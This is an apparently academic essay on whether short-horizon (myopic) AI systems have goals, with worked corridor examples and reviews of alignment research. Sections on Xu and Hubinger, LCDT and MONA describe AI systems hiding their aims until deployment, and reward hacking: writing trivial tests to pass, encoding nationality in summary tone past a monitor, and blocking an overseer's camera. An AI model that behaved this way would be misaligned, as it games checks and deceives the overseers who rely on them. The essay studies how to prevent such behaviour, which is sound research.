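# Whether short-sighted (myopic) systems count as goal-directed by their behaviour

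## The question, and the tools for asking it

Goal-directedness means acting to bring about some result. Most people would say that a chess player is goal-directed and a falling stone is not, but they are less sure about thermostats, plants and a good deal of software. Myopic systems are also doubtful cases. A myopic system optimises only over a short horizon, so only outcomes in the near future affect which action it takes. The horizon can be short because of the system's objective, the depth of its search or the signals that trained it. Philosophers and psychologists seldom treat foresight as a condition of having a goal, but it is a condition in much of the writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

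A video service could use either of two recommenders. The click recommender estimates how likely the user is to click on each video now, and shows the video with the highest estimate. The planner sometimes shows a video with a lower estimate because its model predicts more viewing later on. We would naturally say that the planner's goal is to keep the user coming back. The click recommender is harder to describe. Its goal may be the next click, which it pursues afresh each time, or it may have no goal and only follow the rule of showing the video with the highest estimate.

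Both short-sighted and long-horizon systems exist in practice. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, compared recommenders of both kinds on simulated users before testing a long-horizon one on YouTube. Each simulated user had 200 units of time, chose among three recommended documents by topic, and discovered a document's quality only after consuming it. A document took 4 units of time, but a good one gave part of that back, so quality lengthened the session. Random recommendations earned an average return of 159.2 per session, a recommender that scored only the immediate response earned 166.3, and the best long-horizon version earned 174.6. The short-sighted recommender therefore beat random recommendations on whole-session engagement, which it never optimised, so good long-run results are weak evidence of a long-run aim. *Session-Level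 Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) reports a similar pattern in estimates from logged data, where training on immediate positive feedback produced part of the session-long gain that came from optimising the session explicitly.

A myopic recommender and a far-sighted one sometimes make the same choice. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi et al., 2019) describes a toy model with two kinds of item, "Choc" and "Kale". At any given level of user satisfaction, Choc draws more immediate engagement, but it gradually lowers satisfaction, while Kale raises it. A system that optimises the next response always recommends Choc. The best long-run recommendation is Kale when satisfaction is low and Choc once satisfaction passes a certain level. Someone who watched the two systems serve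 only users above that level could not tell them apart, because both would recommend Choc.

### Three kinds of criterion

People who disagree about the click recommender may be using different criteria for having a goal. A behavioural criterion depends only on what a system does or would do. The best-known example is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An internal criterion requires something inside the system, such as a representation of the goal or a search process that compares actions by how well they serve it. A historical criterion depends on what the system was selected, trained or built to do. Teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, uses this kind of history to explain what a state represents or aims at.

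Writers on AI usually discuss only the behavioural and internal kinds. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) distinguishes using the intentional stance to predict an agent's behaviour from explaining how the agent represents and uses its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make the same distinction, between "behavioral" and "mechanistic" approaches, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

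Internal and behavioural criteria can classify the same program differently. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses minimax, working through the possible continuations and picking the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up each position in a giant table and plays the move it finds there. The two programs play identically. On an internal criterion that requires search, only the minimax program has the goal of winning. On a behavioural criterion, the answer depends on which behaviour counts. If only actual games under the usual rules count, the programs are equally goal-directed. If games under other rules also count, the programs differ. When the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax program, which reads the rules, still plays perfectly, while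 the table program keeps making its old moves and loses.

The historical criterion gives yet another result, because whatever worked out the table's entries did so in order to win. One commenter on Shah's post accepts that some goal picks out the table's behaviour from all possible behaviours, and adds that this goal need not be inside the system or long-term. That would fit the click recommender. Engineers trained it on clicks because they wanted clicks, so on a historical criterion we can reasonably say its goal is to get the next click, however mechanically it picks videos.

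Each of the three must be used with care. Shah holds that search inside a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. Many people are goal-directed without having a goal written into their brains from which they read off their actions, and a program could search its possible actions for one whose name begins with the letter A without being goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) names two weaknesses of behavioural evidence. A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, so failure does not prove that it has no goal. A system with one goal may also act as though it had another when that serves its purposes. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, which are small classifiers meant to decode beliefs and plans from a model's internal activations.

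Rajcic and Søgaard raise a difficulty for both behavioural and internal tests, which they call granularity. A mouse running through a maze to some cheese might want that particular piece or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or to claim it now and eat it later. Both goals in each pair predict the same run unless someone builds a maze in which they would lead to different behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. That conclusion seems stronger than the examples require, since a further experiment can often separate two candidate goals. But granularity does matter for horizons, because a system trying to get the next click would recommend the same video as one trying to get many clicks whenever today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's clicks.

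Some evaluation scales mix internal and behavioural criteria without distinguishing them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces one from a protocol called FIT-Eval, which grades how far a system forms and keeps a stable goal. Level 0 reads "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive", and a system reaches level 2 if it maintains goals within a single context or a short horizon. A system can meet either half of the level 0 description without meeting the other. *Goal-Directedness*, an encyclopedia entry on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the term "implicit goal-directedness" for agents that represent no goal and map each situation straight to an action, but whose actions still bring the environment to a certain state. The click recommender could be graded level 0 or level 2, depending on which words of the scale the grader treats as decisive.

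### A corridor with two payments

We can state all this exactly using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A small example introduces them. A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The system starts in cell 1 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Entering cell 0 earns a reward of 1, and entering cell 4 earns a reward of 10. Either one ends the run. All other moves earn a reward of 0.

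The payments are rewards: a reward is a number assigned to a step, standing for how good that step is by the goal under discussion. A policy is the rule that gives the system's action, or its probabilities of acting, in each situation, so it amounts to the system's complete behaviour. In the corridor a policy can be as short as three entries, one each for cells 1, 2 and 3. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. If the rewards of a run are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, their discounted total is

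r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At γ = 0, every term after the first is zero, so only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 1, rewards count equally no matter how late they arrive. Ie and colleagues used these two settings for their short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders, respectively. The situation was the user's condition, the action was a set of recommended items, and the reward was engagement.

A value function gives the expected total discounted reward from a situation, or from an action in that situation, if the system acts well afterwards. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the cell it leads to. Moving right from cell 3 brings an immediate reward of 10. That reward is worth 10γ from cell 2, which is one step further away, and 10γ² from cell 1. The table gives the value of each move at two settings of γ.

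| Cell | Left, γ = 0 | Right, γ = 0 | Left, γ = 0.9 | Right, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 7.29 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 8.1 | 10 |

At γ = 0 the system goes left from cell 1, is indifferent in cell 2, and goes right from cell 3. At γ = 0.9 it goes right from every cell, and cells 1, 2 and 3 have the values 8.1, 9 and 10. Moving left from cell 2 has the value 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, because the value of a move is calculated as if the system acts optimally afterwards, which here means turning round at cell 1.

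The system's choice in cell 1 changes at γ ≈ 0.32, above which 10γ² exceeds 1. Below that value the system takes the reward of 1 next door, and above it the system walks three steps for the reward of 10. In cell 2, going right is best for any γ above 0, and in cell 3 it is best at every γ. A small change in γ, from 0.31 to 0.33, therefore reverses the first move from cell 1, even though a much larger one, from 0.4 to 0.99, leaves the policy unchanged.

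At γ = 0, the same question arises for the corridor system as for the click recommender, but in a smaller case. We can describe the system as wanting the largest reward within one step, or as following the rule "left in cell 1, right in cell 3". Both descriptions fit every move it makes in this corridor.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

One behavioural criterion says that a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises something, usually a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes in order of preference. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah argued that this criterion excludes nothing. He was responding to a line of reasoning in AI safety. That reasoning starts from theorems showing that an agent which does not choose as if it maximised expected utility follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does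 worse and in at least one situation is certain to do better. A very capable agent would presumably avoid most dominated strategies, so it would look like a utility maximiser, which seems to imply that it must have goals.

Shah shows that this step fails, using a construction that works for any policy. Let h be the history of everything the system has observed and done, and let a be the next action. Define U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step and any departure from it scores less, so the policy maximises U. In the corridor, a system that paces endlessly between cells 1 and 2 gets neither of the two rewards, but it maximises the function that gives 1 for moving right in cell 1 and left in cell 2.

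The construction needs a small change when runs can end. Suppose the policy to be rationalised is "always go left". From cell 1, this policy gets a reward of 1 and the run ends. A system that paced between cells 1 and 2 instead would get 0 for each move right and 1 for each move left. At γ = 0.9, its discounted total would be 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, so pacing would beat the policy that U was supposed to reward. If U permanently stops giving reward from the first departure from the policy, the construction covers the corridor too.

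U rewards each correct action immediately, so a system with γ = 0 maximises it as well as any other system could. Under this description, even the patient walk from cell 1 to cell 4 is a perfectly short-sighted pursuit of U. If maximising some utility function were enough for having a goal, every system would have a goal with a horizon of a single step.

Shah's examples of behaviour without a goal are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly filled-in table. All three maximise a utility function of this kind, and nobody can exploit them by offering them bad trades. He allows that no one would build such agents, but that is a fact about builders, not a consequence of the theorems. Another reply is that training would never produce a system with such peculiar utilities, because training rewards results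 in the world. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorems either. It relies on the system's history, so the purely behavioural criterion remains as empty as before.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez grants that the argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection. He thinks the question is whether utility maximisation is the best or simplest explanation of what a system does. U fails this test badly because writing it down takes as long as writing down the policy, and nobody could use it to predict a move without already knowing the move.

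A behavioural criterion therefore has to restrict the goals it allows, require that the goal explain something, or do both. An obvious restriction is to let utility depend only on states of the world and not on the system's own record of actions. In the corridor, this would mean assigning a fixed reward to each cell. A system that follows a random table, going left from cell 2 on some visits and right on others, can then count as a maximiser only if the two moves have exactly the same value. Some empty goals still meet this restriction, because a function that assigns zero reward everywhere makes every policy optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point with a maze that contains no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. Even with rewards in the corridor, every move from cell 2 is optimal at γ = 0, because no reward lies within one step. Shah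 also doubts that utilities over states can capture everything people care about, and sees no reason to assume that an AI system would have them.

The demand for explanation is closer to Shah's suggestion that a goal should allow an observer to predict what a system will do in new circumstances. He wants "human well-being" to count as a goal and "the particular policy" not to, but admits that he has no theoretical way to separate such cases. The corridor shows how such a test might work, and that it needs care with short-sighted systems. If the two rewards are swapped, so that cell 0 gives 10 and cell 4 gives 1, a system that recomputes its choices at γ = 0.9 turns round and goes left everywhere. At γ = 0 it still goes left from cell 1 and right from cell 3, so an observer might conclude that it was following a fixed rule all along. If entering cell 0 instead gives a reward of −1, the system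 at γ = 0 now goes right from cell 1, while a fixed three-line table still goes left.

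## What "myopic" can mean, and whether short-horizon training produces it

At γ = 0, the corridor system goes left from cell 1 because its objective gives no weight to the reward of 10 in cell 4, three steps away. Two other systems would make the same move for different reasons. A two-move searcher discounts at γ = 0.9 but looks only two moves ahead. It can't reach cell 4 in two moves, so the best reward it can find is the 1 in the cell to the left. A table learner keeps one number for each move in each cell and picks the move with the higher number. During training, it shifted each number towards the move's immediate reward and ignored later ones. Moving right from cell 1 never brought an immediate reward, so that number stayed at 0 while the number for moving left rose to 1.

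Each system is myopic in a different sense. The system at γ = 0 has a short-horizon objective, so it aims only at near outcomes. The two-move searcher has a short look-ahead, whatever its aim. The table learner had short-horizon training, which credited each action only with its near results. With one more move of search, the two-move searcher switches to going right, because it then finds that going right is worth 8.1. Deeper search doesn't change what the system at γ = 0 does, and the table learner will keep going left until someone retrains it.

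A system can also be myopic in one of these senses and far-sighted in the other two. Take a chess program that searches two moves ahead, aims to win the game, and learned to rate positions from the results of whole games. Only its look-ahead is short, and its ratings partly make up for the search it doesn't do. A trading program might have only a short-horizon objective. It aims at today's profit, but it simulates the market two years ahead to judge what other traders will pay this afternoon, and its developers picked it from many versions by its profit over a full year. (A daily aim can do well on a yearly score as long as today's trades don't affect tomorrow's prices.)

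A program could be trained to copy a grandmaster's moves, with each move scored as soon as it is made. If it learned to do this by searching deeply for a win, it would have a distant aim and a long look-ahead, even though no training signal reached past a single move. For this reason, Mark Xu and Hubinger distinguish "myopic training" from "myopic cognition" in *Open Problems in Myopia*, and warn that the training does not guarantee the cognition.

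### Objectives with a horizon of one step

Xu and Hubinger call an agent time-limited myopic if it gives no weight to anything after the present step (γ = 0). Alignment researchers became interested in such agents because of concerns about deception. An AI system that hides its aims during training to pursue them later gives up something now for a later gain, and a system indifferent to later gains would seem to have no reason to do that.

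Xu and Hubinger test this idea with a button that adds 1 to the reward in the current episode, or run, and subtracts 10 from the reward in the next. A time-limited myopic agent should press it, but they describe several ways it might not, even if it gives the next episode no weight.

One way depends on similarity between episodes. Suppose the agent knows that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, it can infer that its predecessor pressed too, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor presumably refrained, and it gets 0. Refraining looks better by 9, and the whole difference is within the present episode. Treating one's own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose is called superrationality.

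Uncertainty about which episode it is in can have the same effect on an agent. If a press instead carries a penalty of 10 in every episode after the thousandth, an agent that puts probability p on being past that point expects 1 − 10p from pressing, so it refrains once p exceeds 10%.

Uncertainty about who performs which action can also make myopic agents cooperate. Suppose two myopic players each score 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 2 and the other player scores −1. Against a cooperator, defecting scores higher. Now suppose the game swaps the players' actions half the time before scoring them. When one cooperates and the other defects, each now scores (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 on average. Cooperating then gives 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator, and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector, so it is better whatever the other player does.

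All these agents have one-step objectives, but an observer would probably take their behaviour for investment in the future. The opposite mistake is also possible. An agent with the myopic goal "do not press the button" would refrain every time without considering the penalty. Xu and Hubinger, like Shah, note that any behaviour fits some utility function, but they don't expect this to matter much in practice.

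Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, has proposed a more general way to describe horizons. Let fₙ(i) be the weight of the reward at step i in the decision at step n. Under absolute myopia, fₙ(i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise, so only the reward at step n counts in the decision at that step. An objective is dynamically consistent if the weights depend on i alone, so that each reward has the same weight in every decision. Demski suggests using "myopic" broadly for any objective that lacks this consistency.

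A system can be dynamically consistent and still have a short horizon, as ordinary discounting shows. With a discount factor γ above 0, the decision at step n gives the reward at step i a weight of γⁱ/γⁿ. Since γⁿ is the same for every reward that decision weighs, dropping it doesn't change the choice. Every decision can therefore use the weights γⁱ, so the objective is consistent. This holds even at γ = 0.3, where the corridor system takes the reward of 1 and gives up the 10.

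An inconsistent objective can have a very long horizon. Suppose a system divides each reward by 1 plus the delay, and it can have a reward of 1 after ten steps or 1.5 after eleven. It values these at 1/11 ≈ 0.09 and 1.5/12 ≈ 0.13, so it plans to wait for the larger one. Ten steps later, the values are 1 and 0.75, and it takes the smaller reward. This system gives some weight to every future reward, however distant, but it is myopic in Demski's broad sense.

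### Self-fulfilling predictions

An absolutely myopic system can still steer the world through its present output. For example, a forecaster might announce each Monday whether a certain bank will survive the week, scoring 1 for a correct forecast. The bank survives 80% of the time when the forecaster announces survival, but fails 95% of the time when it announces failure, because frightened depositors withdraw their money. A forecaster that maximises its expected score for this week alone will therefore announce failure, which usually brings down the bank. Its behaviour still fits the definition of absolute myopia, because it gives up nothing now for a later gain.

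In response to Demski's definitions, Hubinger argued that what an objective is about matters as well as its horizon. An objective can concern the state of the world, the agent's own experience, or only the agent's output. He thinks that an objective about the world too easily leads to full agency, and that an agent concerned with its own experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself. He wants an objective about the output that disregards what the output causes. For the bank forecaster, such an objective might reward the announcement that best matches past records of similar banks, regardless of how depositors will react.

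Demski worried that this distinction might be empty, because we can turn any goal about the world into a goal about outputs by giving each output the expected value of its consequences. Hubinger replied that he meant a function of the output that doesn't go through those consequences. This reply preserves the distinction but makes it depend on how a system works. No behavioural criterion could separate two forecasters that make the same announcement in every situation, even if one calculates how depositors will react and the other applies a rule that happens to agree.

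At the far end of the scale, *Myopia Mythology* describes systems that care only about "local validity" and suggests that it probably no longer makes sense to call them agents. Its main example is a world-model, which answers each question as well as it can in isolation. The part of the click recommender that estimates the chance of a click is similar, since it only answers questions. If there is a goal of getting clicks, it comes in when the recommender uses those answers to choose a video.

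### A decision theory that ignores other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* calls Demski's definitions too weak to rule out deception and instead restricts how the agent reasons. It starts from causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected effects. The agent works out those effects from a causal graph, a diagram that shows what influences what. The only change in LCDT, short for "Lonely" causal decision theory, is that before choosing, the agent cuts the last link of every path from its present decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. It therefore reasons as if it cannot affect those decisions, and uses fixed probabilities for them.

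One test problem shows what this is meant to achieve. An agent cannot tell whether it is in training, where defecting earns 1 and ends the run, or in deployment, where defecting earns 4. Cooperating earns nothing and moves the agent to the next stage. With one training stage followed by one deployment stage, an agent that always defects earns 1. An agent that defects with probability 5/8 at each stage earns about 1.56 on average, because it sometimes cooperates in training and then defects in deployment. The LCDT agent always defects. In training, its action passes through an overseer whose decision it believes it cannot affect, so it chooses based only on the deployment stage, where defecting is best. Because it also defects in training, its overseers can catch it there.

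*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* acknowledges that this restriction would stop an LCDT agent from even asking a person to open a door, since the agent would expect the request to have no effect. The agent also needs a world-model that labels the other decision-makers. If it modelled a person as a mechanism with no single part that makes decisions, it would cut no links and could deceive that person freely.

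Critics also objected to calling LCDT agents myopic, because they can still plan for distant results, such as building a factory, as long as no decision-maker stands between the action and the result. One defender suggested "selective myopia" instead, but one critic still found the word "myopia" misleading.

The corridor example supports the objection. An LCDT agent in cell 1 that discounts at γ = 0.9 treats its own later moves as fixed, so it must assume something about them. If it assumes that it will keep going right, moving right is worth 8.1 and it heads for cell 4. If it assumes that it will stand still afterwards, moving right is worth 0 and it takes the reward of 1. If it assumes that its later moves will be random, moving right is worth about 3.7, which is still more than 1, so it moves right. The agent's horizon here therefore depends on what it assumes about its later moves, not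 on cutting the links. LCDT restricts the kinds of path through which an agent tries to have effects, but it doesn't limit how far into the future those paths can run.

### Training with a discount factor of zero

These distinctions concern what a system aims at and how it reasons, but developers mostly control how it learns. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether training with γ = 0 is enough to produce short-sighted behaviour. They had a learner play a prisoner's dilemma against its past self, so that its reward depended on its current and previous moves.

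| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating immediately, but lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation is worthwhile only when the discount factor γ is above 1/2, so a learner with γ = 0 should defect every time.

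Training with γ = 0 did produce myopic behaviour when the learning algorithm was plain REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely when a good reward follows. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies from the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The individual learners still used γ = 0, but large populations often ended up cooperating. Shorter intervals made this more common because selection happened more often.

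Selecting learners after an interval of many steps can reward an earlier sacrifice, so this was arguably never wholly short-horizon training. That explains some of the results. When Krueger and colleagues used a different outer procedure, which maximised the total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. They suggest that the procedure copies a learner that cooperates now because it probably also cooperated a step ago and is therefore collecting a higher reward.

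The clearest counterexample comes from an experiment with no outer procedure. Krueger and colleagues trained a system by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. They set γ = 0 and had the system act at random 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. If both previous moves were equally common, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so the system would learn to defect. But because the system tends to repeat its previous move, it mostly defects just after defecting, when the reward is −1/2, and mostly cooperates just after cooperating, when the reward is 0. The two estimates therefore stay close together, and cooperation persists. The system behaves as if it were investing in its next round, although it estimates only immediate reward and its own habits distort those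 estimates.

A second test used prediction instead of rewards. The learner had to guess two random numbers, both with an average of 0. A guess above 0.5 for the second number made the first number perfectly predictable in the next round. Such a guess raises the expected squared error of the current round by at least 0.25, so a learner that minimises only the current round's error should guess 0. The plain algorithm again did this, while learners in large populations often guessed above 0.5.

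Krueger and colleagues also tried the population method on a simulated news recommender whose articles shifted readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. With 20 learners and intervals of 10 steps, the recommender became more accurate than one trained without the method, but readers' interests drifted more and the mix of readers changed faster. The extra drift appeared only when accuracy was above 60%. The researchers built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the results aren't evidence of how often real recommenders behave this way. They do show that changing the learning procedure can lengthen a system's apparent horizon even when its performance is measured the same way.

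As a remedy, they rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that invested in one copy would leave the benefit to another learner. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain training in most settings, though cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and one-step intervals. The remedy did not work well in the news simulation.

### Training on the next token

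A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its basic training scores how well it predicts each next token. This training is less short-horizon than it looks in a transformer, the usual design for these models, because later positions can read intermediate results computed at earlier ones. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total error across all positions, so an error at the fiftieth token can lead training to change what the model computes at the tenth.

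Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much models use this. They compared two explanations for why a model's internal state often contains information about later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something that doesn't help with the present token because it will help with later ones. Under "breadcrumbs", what helps with the present token happens to help with later ones too. To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later positions could not alter computations at earlier ones. The difference in performance between an ordinary model and a myopic one measures how much pre-caching helps.

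They first built a task that requires preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers x. At each position it must usually return the current x, but with probability p it must instead return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small model does much better if it calculates each sine when the number arrives and stores it. Always answering 0 gives an error of 1.26. At p = 0.3, ordinary training reduced the error to 0.0030, while myopic training reduced it only to 1.03. Even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the stored sines are never needed, the ordinary model calculated them in advance and had an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model.

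The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million short passages. The prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. They also trained a model to predict only the present token while reading the stored results of a frozen ordinary model. It scored 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's error by only about 0.02 per token. GPT-2 seems to compute mostly what helps it predict the present token, and later predictions reuse those results.

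Wu and colleagues found that the gap grew with model size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But those runs started from models that had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from having to undo what the models had learned. This makes the result weaker evidence about what myopic training would produce from scratch.

Later work suggests that the task matters as much as model size. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) used simple linear maps to read tokens up to five places ahead from Gemma 2's internal state. The features that most resembled pre-caching contributed less to these readings than other features at every distance, which favours breadcrumbs for ordinary text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much of a model's computation before each output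 relates to later tokens. For strings generated by a formal grammar, the computation related mainly to the next few tokens. When the task was to find a path, it also held a comparatively large amount of information about later tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next one. Next-token training therefore seems to allow longer look-ahead when the task requires it.

A model can also produce far-sighted behaviour without preparing anything for later tokens. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that models trained on next-token prediction write coherent paragraphs. A model that predicts chess commentary well, for instance, must continue the players' plans.

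In any case, "trained on the next token" describes only part of how developers make current language models. Many models also go through reinforcement learning over long episodes, in which a model works through a whole task and a reward for the result credits the tokens that led to it. This gives early actions a direct incentive to serve later results. Farquhar and colleagues had already remarked in January 2025 that developers were training with longer horizons. (The "time horizon" that evaluators report for AI models is something else. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete, and does not measure how far ahead the model plans.)

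### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way to keep reinforcement learning short-sighted and still get useful long-term behaviour. Their concern was multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want, and at least two of those actions work only in combination. Their method, MONA, optimises each action only for the reward it receives at that step, as at γ = 0. That reward has two parts:

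r = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the ordinary immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how the action turns out. In the corridor, an overseer could give every step to the right an approval larger than the adjacent reward of 1. A system with γ = 0 would then walk to cell 4, but it would collect approval at each step and give no weight to the 10 until the last step.

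They tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two tasks of two steps each. In the first task, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. One reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, and a second on how many of them the code passed. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary reinforcement learning also used the second reward to train the test-writing step. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests that it had never seen.

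The second task was to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model conveyed the nationality through the summary's tone. In one example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

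Two steps are too few to learn much about long horizons, so Farquhar and colleagues also used a small grid world. An agent must push a box into a hole for a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. By pushing one box in front of the camera, the agent can drop both boxes into the hole and collect 2, and the extra reward outweighs the penalty for a detour of nearly 100 steps. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, but with a longer horizon it blocked the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but even with very noisy approval, some horizons gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

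The results depend on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion with the outcome of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision. Training still optimised only one step, but the reward now reflected real consequences, and the model again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. A one-step objective is therefore not short-sighted if its reward depends on later outcomes.

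In these experiments, training each step separately removed the incentive to set up a later payoff, and the hacks that depended on a later payoff did not appear. This is a narrower result than showing that short-horizon training produces short-sighted systems. The MONA agents still did things that were useful later, because the overseer rewarded them for it. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that a behaviour may still appear after the incentive for it is removed. If developers give a model a lasting character, that character might lead it to pursue multi-step hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

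## Dennett's intentional stance applied to short-horizon systems

Dennett's intentional stance identifies a system's aims by what we have to assume about them to predict what it will do. We could use it to ask what a system trained on single steps aims at, which the training does not settle. If assuming a short-sighted aim sometimes gives the best predictions, then some short-sighted systems have goals by this standard.

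### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) explains the idea with the example of playing chess against a computer. One way to predict the computer's reply is to trace the electrical energy from the keyboard through every component to the printed move. This is the physical stance, which bases predictions on an object's actual state and the laws of nature. It would work in principle, but the calculation is hopelessly long. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when they expect no response from an unplugged computer.

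A player who has a copy of the program can follow its instructions by hand instead. This is the design stance, in which we assume each part does what it is supposed to do and ignore what it is made of. We treat an alarm clock this way when we expect it to ring at the time we set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent did better to take the intentional stance and ask what the most rational move would be, given the goals of chess, the rules and the information the computer had. The intentional stance is riskier than the design stance because its predictions fail when the program plays badly as well as when the machine breaks down.

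In the 1971 paper, Dennett claimed that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer helps people predict it, not that the computer really has them. He called the choice of stance pragmatic. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance has beliefs in the fullest sense, and desires along with them. The argument for short-sighted goals depends on this later claim.

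1. A system has a goal if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably, in many situations, and better than a description of its design does.
2. The intentional stance assumes that a system rationally pursues some desire, but that desire need not concern the distant future.
3. The intentional stance predicts some short-horizon systems better than a description of their design does.

Therefore, some short-horizon systems have goals.

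"Better" has to mean better for the effort involved, since anyone who could run a program by hand would always predict it correctly. Premise 1 is only that good prediction is enough for having a goal, so someone who thinks a badly predicted system could also have one can still accept the argument.

### Does a rational agent need a distant aim?

To use Dennett's intentional stance, we decide to treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. We then work out what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. The method sets no limit on how near or far in the future the wanted result can be. Dennett's list of basic human desires includes comfort and the absence of pain as well as survival.

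The earlier paper has a similar example, in which a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We expect the mouse to go for the cheese, without needing a view about its plans for tomorrow. Dennett writes that rationality here means nothing more than optimal design relative to a goal or a weighted set of goals. His examples of goals in chess include winning pieces, which a player can sometimes do in one move.

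The word "ought" in the recipe may be a difficulty for premise 2. Dennett ties an animal's desires to its needs, above all survival and reproduction, which are long-term. If a recommender ought to want what its owners need, then perhaps it ought to want loyal customers. The click recommender would then be bad at pursuing a long-term goal, rather than good at pursuing the next click. But Dennett also holds that a system really believes whatever the most predictive interpretation ascribes to it, and the same should go for desires. Suppose a lurid video would win a click now but drive the user away for good. We can correctly predict that the recommender will show the video if we assume that it wants the next click, but not if we assume that it wants loyal customers. So it seems best to use the rules about what a system ought to want to make first guesses, and to revise those guesses if they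 predict its behaviour badly.

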